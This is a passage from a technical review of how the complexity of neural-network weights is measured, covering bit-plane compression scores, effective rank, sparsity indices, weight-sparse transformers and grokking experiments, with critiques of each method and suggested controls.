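The first three layouts keep each kernel's weights together and barely change the score. Spreading a kernel's weights apart moves the ratio for both ResNets toward that of random weights. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues conclude that the structure QuBD detects in convolutional layers lies within the kernels.

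I think that's right, and it is some of the paper's best evidence that training changes how the weights are arranged and not just their sizes.

All the layouts contain the same digits, so neither clipping nor the share of ones can explain a difference between them. In ResNet-18, at least 12.5 points of the drop on one of the top bit-planes must come from how the digits are arranged. This is probably because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, which makes neighbouring weights in a kernel similar too.

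The 12.5 points don't measure a real difference in complexity, though. A short program can convert one layout into the other, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is almost the same in both. The layout with spread-out kernels looks more complex only because related weights are no longer in the same block. A high score can therefore mean that the weights have little structure or that the layout splits their structure across blocks.

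The small changes for the other three models are weak evidence that their scores don't depend on layout, because nearly all of their weights are in layers that most of these layouts leave unchanged. A better test would be to reorder the neurons at random and score the network again. Reordering changes which weights share a block but not the function the network computes.

### Do the tables add anything?

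QuBD differs from running gzip on a weight file in two ways: it splits rounded weights into bit-planes, and it uses the CTM table. The comparisons in the paper mostly point to the bit-planes as the source of its advantage. BDM on the signs alone uses the same table, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues say it doesn't track learning meaningfully. They also found that gzip, which doesn't use the table, showed the trends more clearly on the bit-planes than on the raw weights. They give no numbers for this comparison in the text and set it aside because gzip has no formal connection to Kolmogorov complexity. But gzip gives a true upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, unlike a BDM score.

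The drop in the fully connected networks also suggests that the table isn't essential. QuBD fell by 90% to 97% over eight bit-planes. A single plane that still looked random would keep the total at 12.5% of its starting value or more, so even the lowest plane must have lost most of its patterns. The simplest explanation is that most of the weights rounded to the same few values, perhaps because weight decay had shrunk them close to zero. That would also reduce the entropy of the rounded weights and their compressed size under almost any compressor.

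The table's influence is also limited when the differences are subtle, although it could matter more there. Among the 12-bit strings that Zenil and colleagues list, the values range from 27 bits for a simple alternating string to 37.4 bits for the most complex. If 4-by-4 blocks have a similarly narrow range, the number of distinct patterns affects the score more than which patterns they are. When a trained layer and its random counterpart both contain every pattern, the table adds the same amount to both scores.

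You could measure the table's contribution by giving every pattern the same value and scoring the same bit-planes again. If the 100 models kept nearly the same order and the training trends looked the same, the results would depend on counting repeated blocks, and the small Turing machines would have added very little.

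## Rank and sparsity scores

Rank scores come from the singular values of the whole matrix, so they need no rounding grid or blocks. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it stretches by different factors and maps to perpendicular output directions. These factors are the singular values, and the rank is the number of them that aren't zero. Specifying a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix takes 19,900 numbers if its rank is 10 and a million if it has full rank, so it's natural to read low rank as simplicity.

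In trained networks, hardly any singular value is exactly zero, so the plain rank is usually the maximum. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a softer count. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get the shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The entropy of these shares is the spectral entropy, and the effective rank is its exponential:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

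A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4, and this falls toward 1 as one of the values becomes much larger than the rest. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank stays the same if you rotate the matrix or multiply it by a constant, as when all the weights shrink by the same factor. Another common measure, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one.

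Suppose a layer has singular values of 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to 10.3, so the shares are 0.971 for the first and 0.0097 for each of the others, and the spectral entropy is 0.164. Two other counts in use give quite different impressions of this layer.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Effective rank | 1.18 |
| Stable rank | 1.00 |
| Directions needed to cover 95% of the sum | 1 of 4 |
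| Singular values above a thousandth of the matrix's norm | 4 of 4 |

Most of these measures suggest that the layer uses one direction, but the next layer can change which directions matter. If it multiplies the strong direction by 0.01 and the weak ones by 100, the two layers together have singular values of 0.1, 10, 10 and 10, and an effective rank of 3.06. The strong direction is then the only one you could delete with little effect. The same problem appeared in the ReLU example, where rescaling a neuron moved the effective rank from 2 to 1.06. Scoring the product of the two weight matrices solves it for consecutive linear layers, but if there is a ReLU between them, there is no single product to score.

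A high rank doesn't show that a matrix is complex either. The 512-by-512 identity matrix has the highest possible effective rank for its size, but it has a very short description.

### Training settings that lower rank

Weight decay lowers rank most directly where a network multiplies two weight matrices together. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, studied the penalty ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) on a product ABᵀ. The smallest penalty for a direction of strength s in the product is s, reached by putting √s in each matrix. In a single matrix, the penalty for the same direction is ½s². As a direction weakens, the penalty's push toward zero therefore fades in a single matrix but stays constant in a product until the direction disappears.

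Their two-layer linear example shows the difference. Suppose fitting the data requires directions of strength 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the decay strength is 0.4. The product of the two layers ends up with strengths of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. A single matrix trained on the same data divides all five strengths by 1.4, so its effective rank doesn't change.

Kobayashi and colleagues prove that penalizing the two matrices gives the same local minima as penalizing the sum of their product's singular values, if the product is limited to the rank it can reach. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the two penalties also approach each other exponentially fast, so the pressure toward low rank starts long before training ends. Each attention head contains two such products, query with key and value with output. In language models with 125 million weights, stronger decay on the attention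 layers sharply reduced the rank of both products but hardly changed prediction. With decay of 0.1 on the feed-forward layers, test perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with attention decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25.

The effect is weaker in a more recent setup. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that the usual weight decay of 0.1 left the attention matrices of a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely affected the value-output product. So standard training doesn't always produce low rank, and weight decay doesn't affect all parts of a network equally.

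Han and colleagues also found that models trained with stronger weight decay overfit their training data less, and they conjecture that lower rank helps. This is plausible, since dropping weak directions changes the function. But weight decay alters many things, and their experiments don't isolate rank. You could test this by directly cutting the rank of a model trained with weak decay and checking whether it then overfits less.

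Plain stochastic gradient descent adds another mechanism, which Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has a rank of at most 1, so a step on a batch of B examples adds a matrix of rank at most B. Each step also multiplies all the earlier weights by 1 − 2μλ, where μ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Old updates fade away, and only a limited number of recent ones matter. If the layer's norm settles down, the layer ends up within a relative error ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

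B ln(2/ε) / (2μλ).

Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay all lower this limit, but it's very loose. For a layer 10,000 neurons wide, trained with B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008, the limit is about 7,100 when the allowed error is 30%. When the allowed error is 10%, the limit exceeds the layer's width and so doesn't restrict the rank at all. The proof also doesn't directly apply to Adam, which uses a separate step size for each weight and can therefore turn a rank-1 gradient into a high-rank update.

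More importantly for weight scores, the proof requires no assumptions about the data, so it also applies to a network that is memorizing random labels.

Galanti and colleagues confirmed the predicted trends in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected rank. In one comparison among networks that all fit their training data perfectly, smaller batches gave lower rank and better test accuracy, but they may have improved accuracy in other ways. Overall, Galanti and colleagues call the effect of low rank on generalization "marginal". *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also finds that rank falls further as decay increases. In its experiments, moderate decay can improve performance, and models trained with very strong decay have much lower rank but still generalize.

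Small starting weights can have a similar effect. Kobayashi and colleagues cite several proofs that small starting weights lead to low rank in deep linear networks. In a two-layer linear network, a direction initially grows at a rate proportional to its current strength and to how strongly inputs and outputs correlate along it in the data. If all directions start out tiny, those with the strongest correlations reach full size while the rest are still near zero. Stopping training at that point gives a low-rank matrix, even if the other directions would have grown with longer training.

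### Noise that hides low rank

Rank scores can also miss a simple learned structure because the random starting weights remain in the matrix. Suppose a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix starts with random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, and training adds a single direction of strength 10. The learned part has rank 1, but the random part has 1,000 singular values, which fill a predictable range, called the bulk, from about 0 to 2 × 0.02 × √1000, or 1.26.

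The learned direction's singular value is about eight times the largest in the bulk, but the bulk's singular values add up to about 537, so the effective rank falls only from about 805 to 780. The stable rank falls from 250 to 5 because it uses squared singular values, which gives the large ones much more influence.

Now let weight decay shrink the leftover noise while the loss keeps the learned direction at 10.

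| Size of the leftover noise | Effective rank | Stable rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | about 780 | 5.0 |
| One tenth | about 435 | 1.04 |
| One hundredth | about 20 | 1.00 |

The effective rank falls by a factor of almost 40 even though the learned part doesn't change. At the settings DeMoss and colleagues used for grokking, weight decay alone shrinks weights tenfold in about 2,300 steps if the gradient doesn't oppose it. A falling effective rank late in training might therefore show only that the noise is fading.

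Counting only the singular values above the edge of the bulk gives 1 in every row of the table. This count is probably a better score when the noise level is easy to estimate. In a real network, though, the leftover noise may no longer be independent of what the layer learned, and some directions inside the bulk may matter because later layers amplify them.

### Matrices of different shapes

The width of the bulk depends on the shape of the matrix. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a large random matrix with m rows, n ≥ m columns and entries of variance 1/n has singular values between 1 − √(m/n) and 1 + √(m/n). The range is 0 to 2 for a square matrix and 0.5 to 1.5 for a matrix with four times as many columns as rows. Effective rank is higher when the singular values are more even, so it is about 80% of its maximum for an untrained square layer and about 97% for an untrained 4-to-1 layer.

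*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies this bias in another spectral score, the heavy-tail exponent. This exponent describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW thin out, and some researchers use it to judge how well trained a layer is. In ResNet-34 and VGG-19 networks with random weights, the usual method gave some layers much higher exponents than others, even though all the layers were equally untrained. The exponent of the last layer also rose as the network got wider.

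The correction slides a window over each matrix and cuts out overlapping submatrices that all have the same ratio of height to width. It then fits the exponent to the submatrices' pooled eigenvalues. Convolutional layers need a slightly different procedure. With this correction, nearly all layers of the untrained networks got the same score.

Hu and colleagues also used the exponents to decide how many weights to prune from each layer of LLaMA-7B, removing 70% overall. The correction lowered perplexity from 231.76 to 173.49 when they removed the smallest weights, but only from 18.66 to 18.53 with the stronger pruning method SparseGPT. The test on untrained networks is more convincing evidence that the correction removes a bias, because we know those layers should score alike.

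The correction is designed for tail exponents, so it doesn't necessarily fix effective rank. A simple alternative for effective rank is to compare each matrix with a shuffled copy of itself, which has the same shape and values.

### Counting weights that are nearly zero

The simplest sparsity score is the share of weights whose absolute value is below a fixed threshold. This score counts small weights as if they were absent, so it depends on the scale of the weights. If the weights follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.01 gives a score of 38%. Halving every weight raises the score to 68%, although this removes no connections.

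The Hoyer and Gini indices avoid this because they depend only on relative sizes. For n weights,

Hoyer = (√n − Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²)) / (√n − 1).

For the Gini index, sort the weights from smallest to largest in absolute value and let qₖ be the k-th one's share of the total:

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ qₖ (n − k + ½) / n.

The Hoyer and Gini scores are both 0 when all weights have the same magnitude, and both approach 1 when one weight in a long list accounts for nearly all the total magnitude. A large matrix of Gaussian noise scores about 0.20 on Hoyer and 0.41 on Gini, whatever its standard deviation.

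In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested common measures against six criteria, and only Gini met them all. Hoyer fails one because duplicating every entry changes its value. For the four numbers 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, duplication lowers Hoyer from 0.97 to 0.75 but leaves Gini at 0.72. *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) points out that the problem is mild for large matrices. Gini takes longer to compute than Hoyer.

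Neither index measures whether the small weights matter, and many of them evidently do. In the LLaMA-7B experiments, before the correction for shape, removing the smallest 70% of the weights gave a perplexity of 231.76, while removing the same share with Wanda, which uses both a weight's size and how active its input is, gave 24.30.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates, but rank doesn't. The 512-by-512 identity matrix is 99.8% zeros and has a Hoyer index of 0.96. A suitable rotation removes all the zeros and lowers the index to 0, but the effective rank is still 512. A matrix of all ones has no zeros but a rank of 1. The identity and the all-ones matrix both have very short descriptions, so rank and sparsity can order two simple matrices differently.

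### Transformers trained with very few connections

The best case for sparsity comes from networks trained to be sparse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. At many points in the network, they also zeroed all but the largest quarter of the internal signals. This gives the coordinates of those signals a meaning, because rotating the signals would change which values are kept.

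They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and channels and the connections between them) that could do the task. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

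The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote and another classifies its type. An attention head later finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. Across the tasks, deleting only the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake on new inputs. The model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole preceding text to decide whether to close one bracket or two. The researchers reasoned that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is much stronger evidence about what a network computes than any sparsity score, because the prediction could have been wrong.

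The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, and they chose those three because they looked simple. The bracket circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task. The circuits also fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant signals with values from other inputs rather than just their average.

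Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, removing more connections makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They don't expect sparse models to reach the ability of the best dense ones.

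In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A weight passed only if its rule still worked on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Non-zero weights that passed |
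| --- | --- |
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Even so, more than four in five non-zero weights failed in both sparse models. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and they can refer only to nearby words. Drori, who trained the story models, has warned that circuits in sparse models may be interpretable yet unfaithful to how the model works.

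### Imposed sparsity and sparsity found afterwards

The researchers set the number of zeros in these models. A network trained the same way on random labels would have exactly as many, so the evidence that the network found a rule comes from the tests on the circuits, not from the sparsity score.

Imposed sparsity guarantees a short description of the network. If one weight in 1,000 remains, recording the positions takes about 11.4 bits per remaining weight. With another 16 bits for each value, the whole network takes less than 0.03 bits per original weight. That size is an upper bound on the complexity of the network's function, but a large sparse network could still store many memorized answers.

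Nobody fixes the number of small weights in an ordinary network in advance, so a large number could reflect something about the task. It could equally reflect weight decay, and the network may still rely on those weights. Deleting them and measuring the loss shows only whether the network relies on them. Zhou and colleagues could prune half the weights even of networks trained on random labels, so a claim that the network learned a rule also needs a control network, trained with the same settings on data that has no rule to learn.

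## Following a score through training

Some researchers compute the score repeatedly during training and compare its curve with the loss curve, to see when the weights become simpler and whether that happens as the network learns. A score computed only on the finished network can't show this.

### Scores and loss in binarized networks

Sakabe and colleagues followed a score through training in binarized networks, which compute using only the sign of each weight. The networks had two hidden layers and classified MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The researchers trained networks of five sizes, with 200 runs per size and a different sample of 25,000 images for each run. They stopped training once the loss on held-out images had not improved for five epochs (passes through the training images).

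After every training step, they computed the BDM score of the signs and the entropy of the same 4-by-4 blocks. They then processed the curves:

1. Average the loss and both scores over each epoch.
2. Drop the last five epochs, when the network may have begun to overfit.
3. Take logarithms and smooth each curve.
4. Rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1.
5. Correlate each score with the training loss, and resample the runs to get a 95% confidence interval.

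The table shows the intervals for the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two curves are related by a rising straight line.

| Neurons in the hidden layers | BDM and loss | Entropy and loss | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 4 | 0.72–0.81 | 0.45–0.53 | 51.5% |
| 16 and 8 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.55–0.63 | 67.8% |
| 32 and 16 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.69–0.74 | 79.8% |
| 64 and 32 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.82–0.83 | 85.9% |
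| 128 and 64 | 0.91 | 0.85–0.87 | 89.0% |

BDM follows the loss more closely than entropy does at every size. Both scores are computed only from the weights' signs, so shrinking the weights can't lower them, which rules out one of the main confounds. However, some of the correlations are based on very few points. Sakabe and colleagues excluded runs shorter than ten epochs, which left 175 runs at the smallest size and 195 at the next. After they dropped the last five epochs, a ten-epoch run contributed only five smoothed points.

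### The same correlation on pure noise

In the control, the network with 32 and 16 hidden neurons was trained on random inputs and labels for 15 epochs. BDM correlated with the loss at 0.72 to 0.77, and entropy at 0.76 to 0.80.

Sakabe and colleagues attribute BDM's lead over entropy to real structure in the data because the lead disappears on noise. But the correlation is still about 0.75 on noise, which has no learnable structure, so most of the 0.91 on real digits could have the same cause, whatever that is.

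Sakabe and colleagues' journal version, published in May 2026, makes this problem clearer. It adds datasets and a second control, which uses real digits with shuffled labels. Both controls gave similar results across five architectures. The table shows one network for each dataset, each with between 3,872 and 5,440 weights.

| Training data | Test accuracy | BDM and loss | Entropy and loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
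| MNIST digits | 79.5% | 0.92–0.94 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Artificial wave signals | 96.5% | 0.71–0.77 | 0.36–0.45 |
| Phone motion data, summary features | 73.7% | 0.63–0.74 | 0.68–0.77 |
| Phone motion data, raw signals | 50.9% | 0.49–0.64 | 0.57–0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 73.1% | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.17 |
| MNIST digits, shuffled labels | – | 0.65–0.71 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Random inputs and labels | – | 0.74–0.79 | 0.75–0.80 |

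BDM correlates with the loss much more strongly on pure noise than on Fashion-MNIST, where the network gets 73% of new images right. On the wave signals, which the network learns almost perfectly, the correlation is about the same as on noise. So the strength of the correlation is a poor guide to whether a network has learned anything.

BDM's lead over entropy is a better guide, but it isn't reliable either. BDM has no lead on the phone data, even though the networks clearly learn to recognize activities. Sakabe and colleagues have no definitive explanation, but they hypothesize that the patterns in this dataset are mainly statistical, which would leave BDM with nothing extra to detect.

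They also describe the controls as memorization, but these networks can't memorize much. Each training sample contains 25,000 labels in ten classes, which take about 83,000 bits to store if they are random. Apart from a small number of normalization settings, the network has only 3,872 one-bit weights, which can hold less than 5% of that. The loss on shuffled labels can therefore fall only a little. Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 hides this by making small and large falls look the same.

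### Why falling curves correlate

Two curves that both fall during training will correlate even if nothing else connects them. Suppose the loss shrinks by 18% per epoch for 15 epochs. The number of epochs left then has a correlation of 0.94 with the loss, although it contains no information about the network. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it equals 1 for any two steadily falling curves.

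More runs don't solve this problem. If the score and the loss both fall in all 200 runs, the confidence interval will be narrow, but it only measures how consistently they fall together. Smoothing the curves makes the problem worse because it removes the short-term changes that could have shown whether the score responds to the loss.

A better analysis would correlate changes from one epoch to the next. But training usually changes both the loss and the score fastest at the start, so these changes can also share a trend. With 200 runs, you could subtract each quantity's average curve across runs, then check whether the score falls unusually fast in the same runs and epochs as the loss.

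You could also compare a network trained on real labels with one trained on shuffled labels at the same training loss. If a score detects a learned rule, it should be lower for the network trained on real labels. This comparison requires the original scores, not the rescaled ones, and networks large enough to fit the shuffled labels. If the score depends on the size of the weights, the two networks should also have the same weight norm.

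### QuBD during overfitting and grokking

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues used their bit-plane score, QuBD, to follow networks with full-precision weights. In fully connected networks with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, more Fashion-MNIST data gave a lower score at every size.

They also tracked the score during training. In a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, it fell at first and then rose as the network began to overfit. They interpret the rise as memorization. In a small vision transformer trained for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, the score fell along with the learning curves.

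The rise is more informative than the falls because the score changes direction while the training loss keeps improving, which a shared downward trend can't explain. But overfitting can also make some weights grow much more than others, since a network can lower its training loss by becoming more confident about examples it already gets right. This would spread the weights over more values on the rounding grid, so the rise could come from greater confidence as well as from stored examples.

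The grokking experiment trained a network on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible sums. The network fit the training sums within a few epochs, but its validation loss reached zero only after about 1,000 epochs. The score stayed high while the validation loss was high, fell once that loss had reached zero, and kept falling.

This order matters for the claim that networks generalize because their weights become simpler, since most of the measured simplification here came after the network had generalized. Plausibly, the weights that had stored individual answers were no longer needed once the rule worked, and then shrank toward zero. If so, the score fell because the network had learned the rule, and it fell too late to explain how the network found it.

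### Could weight decay alone lower the score?

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained the Fashion-MNIST networks with a weight decay of 0.01 but don't report the value for the grokking run. They didn't vary weight decay in any of these experiments, so what follows is an inference.

QuBD's rounding grid keeps the score unchanged when all weights shrink by the same factor. Weight decay can still lower the score if it shrinks weights that receive little gradient while the loss keeps others large, because many of the small weights then round to the same few values.

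How fast this happens depends on how the optimizer applies weight decay. Training on 40,000 images for 100 epochs in batches of 128 takes about 31,300 steps. AdamW shrinks each weight directly, and at the learning rate of 0.0003 used here, a weight with no gradient from the loss would lose about 9% of its size over the whole run. Plain Adam adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales each weight's step to a standard size. The same weight would therefore move toward zero by about 0.0003 per step, however weak the decay is. If it started at 0.03, it would be close to zero after 100 steps.

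Bakhtiarifard and colleagues say they used Adam. If they used plain Adam, weight decay could account for much of the fall in the score. Fashion-MNIST images have many black pixels, and a first-layer weight gets no gradient from an image in which its pixel is zero. Large networks probably also have more weights that the task doesn't need, which would fit the finding that the smallest network's score fell the least.

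The lower scores with more data could have a similar cause. If every network trained for 100 epochs, a network with ten times as much data also took ten times as many steps, which gave its unneeded weights more time to shrink.

Weight decay can shrink the weights even more freely during grokking, because most gradients are tiny once the network fits its training data and do little to oppose the decay. You could test this by repeating the runs without weight decay and with shuffled labels, for the same number of steps.

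### Does a shrinking norm cause grokking?

Some researchers think networks grok because their weights shrink. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained networks with the weight norm fixed at different values. Above a certain norm, w_c, the networks could always fit the training data, but test loss was lowest near w_c and rose on either side.

They argue that a network with a large initial norm, w₀, quickly finds a nearby solution that memorizes the data. Weight decay of strength γ then shrinks the norm as e^(−γt), so the network takes about

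t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

to reach the region where solutions generalize. Halving the weight decay should double the delay. In a small test problem, the time to generalize was indeed inversely proportional to γ, while the time to fit the training data didn't depend on it. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST by using only 1,000 images and enlarging the initial weights. On modular addition, they nearly eliminated the delay by keeping the norm small.

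Varma and colleagues' circuit-efficiency account treats grokking as a competition between a part of the network that memorizes and a part that generalizes. The generalizing part needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs, so weight decay gradually favours it. The weight norm can then fall because the network has found the rule. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that it isn't clear whether the smaller norm or the better solution comes first.

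Observations during ordinary training fit either account. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a spread of only about 15% in the norms of five models with different designs when they generalized. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a real delay between the two. The norm at memorization didn't predict when a network would generalize, but networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner.

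Grokking doesn't require a falling norm, though. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, while the norm kept rising. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites similar results from Kumar and colleagues on modular addition and from Golechha on MNIST. DeMoss and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, so whether a network groks without it evidently depends on the setup.

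Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the causal claim directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The table gives that value relative to the norm at which an unconstrained network generalized.

| Norm held at | Median steps to generalize |
| --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
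| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks could generalize at all of these norms, although a few at the highest value hadn't done so when training ended at 30,000 steps. So a network doesn't have to reach one particular norm to generalize. But the delay roughly doubles with each 10% increase in the norm over most of this range. Rescaling the weights once had little effect because training soon undid the change.

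A follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), traces most of this effect to the network's outputs. Larger weights give larger logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. Truong divided the logits by a constant during training to change their scale without changing the weight norm. Raising the norm by 15% made networks take 3.4 times as long to generalize. Restoring the original logit scale removed 83% of the added delay for one modulus and 89% for another. With squared-error loss, the norm had a smaller effect that didn't work through the logits.

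Other explanations also give the norm an indirect role. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* attributes grokking to the size of each update relative to the weights, a ratio that increases when the weights shrink. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay mainly helps by preventing rounding errors and stopping the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits.

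A norm-matched control can separate the effect of the norm from everything else. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), an extra training signal based on the task's true structure could make networks generalize earlier, even though it raised their norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. The 15 control networks had the same starting weights and data, and the same norm at every epoch, but none of them generalized without the extra signal.

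The same method would work for weight scores. If a score falls equally in a network that groks and in a norm-matched network that doesn't, the fall reflects the norm. If it falls while the total norm is held fixed, overall shrinkage can't be the cause. But some weights can still shrink while others grow, so fixing the total norm wouldn't rule out an effect on QuBD from unneeded weights fading.

### Counting linear mappings

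*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) avoids the problem of weight size by measuring how the network behaves. The paper's linear mapping number estimates how many different linear rules are needed to reproduce that behaviour on a set of inputs.

To compute it, they take 21 evenly spaced points along the straight line from one input to another. If the network's outputs at these points also lie on a straight line, one linear rule covers both inputs, and the pair scores 1. The more the outputs curve, the closer the score is to 0. They put the scores for all pairs into a matrix and take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues, much as the effective rank does with singular values. If the inputs fall into three equal groups, each with its own linear rule, the result is 3. Doubling all the outputs doesn't change the result, because the path they follow keeps its shape.

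The linear mapping number, measured from the first hidden layer to the output, fell steadily between memorization and generalization in small networks trained on each of three tasks: addition modulo 31, combining permutations of four objects, and XOR, which compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit. Its relation to the test loss was nearly linear, while the weight norm's was strongly curved.

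After the XOR network generalized, its linear mapping number rose from about 15 to 20 before falling again, a change that did not appear in the norm. A network can handle each pair of digits as four separate cases, or as three if it treats (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike, which gives 20 or 15 cases for five digits. Because these counts closely match the observed values, Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between the two solutions, but they haven't confirmed this by examining its internal workings.

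The straight-line relation with test loss is weaker evidence, because both quantities fall over the same stretch of training. The result also depends on the layer. In modular addition, the measure levelled off soon after memorization when computed from the embeddings or the second hidden layer. The untrained network also behaved almost linearly, so a low linear mapping number doesn't by itself show that a network has learned a rule.

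## Compressing a network until its behaviour changes

The signs and the last few digits of trained weights both look much like coin flips. Scrambling the signs would stop the network from working, but you can usually drop the last few digits with no visible effect. You can't distinguish these cases with a score computed from the weights alone; you have to run the network as you compress it.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues did a simple version of this with five ImageNet models. QuBD detected structure mainly in the top five of 16 bit-planes, and the models kept most of their accuracy at 4 to 6 bits per weight. They suggest using the score to decide how many bits to keep. The match is encouraging, but the lowest bits of almost any smoothly distributed numbers look random, so the evidence that the network can do without them comes from the accuracy test.

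DeMoss and colleagues discard as much detail from a network's weights as they can while keeping the loss within a tolerance ε, then measure the size of what remains. The idea comes from work on mixing liquids by Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, who smoothed a picture of the liquids before compressing it so that random detail wouldn't dominate the file size. They were free to choose the amount of smoothing, but for a network the loss can determine how much detail to remove.

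### Searching for the smallest network that still works

The procedure has two settings: a threshold τ for cutting rank and a bin width Δ for rounding. It runs as follows:

1. Propose values for τ and Δ.
2. In each weight matrix, divide the singular values by their sum and keep the largest ones until their shares add up to τ. Store the shortened decomposition if it takes fewer numbers than the matrix, and the full matrix otherwise.
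3. Round every stored number to the nearest multiple of Δ, with the same Δ for the whole network.
4. Measure the loss of the rounded network on the training data. Reject the proposal if the loss has moved by ε or more.
5. Otherwise, compress the rounded numbers with bzip2 and record the size.
6. Repeat, and report the smallest size found.

A Bayesian optimizer, which uses the results so far to guess which settings to try next, makes the proposals.

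For a 512-by-128 matrix, the decomposition saves space only if it keeps 102 directions or fewer.

DeMoss and colleagues set ε to 1 in most of their experiments. If the loss is measured in nats, the usual unit, a network that started near zero loss can then worsen until it gives the right answers a typical probability of 37%. This tolerance is generous, but the network would still do far better than guessing among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.7.

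### Complexity that rises and then falls

The networks were small transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Their compressed size rose while they memorized the training examples and fell as they generalized. Networks trained without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size stayed large. Changing ε shifted the curves up or down, but they still rose and fell. Using bzip2 alone had given a nearly flat line, and the new procedure compressed the networks to sizes 30 to 40 times smaller.

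This timing fits the compression explanation better than QuBD's curve on a similar task, where most of the fall came after the network had generalized. DeMoss and colleagues suggest that this change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. Their experiments don't establish that, because the networks that generalized were also the ones under pressure to become compressible.

This is especially true of the regularizer they designed, which gave the smallest networks. It adds random noise to the weights during training, so the network learns to tolerate coarse rounding, and it penalizes the entropy of the singular values, which lowers the effective rank. The compression procedure then removes the numerical precision and rank that this training has made less necessary. A useful control would be to train with the same regularizer on shuffled answers and see whether the compressed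 size also falls.

Detecting the pattern also requires a good enough compression procedure. With rounding alone, the sizes were about twice as large, and the rise and fall disappeared for addition and subtraction in the networks trained with ordinary weight decay. A plausible reason is that leftover noise is spread over all of a matrix's entries. Coarse rounding damages the learned directions along with the noise, whereas reducing the matrix's rank can remove much of the noise and leave those directions intact.

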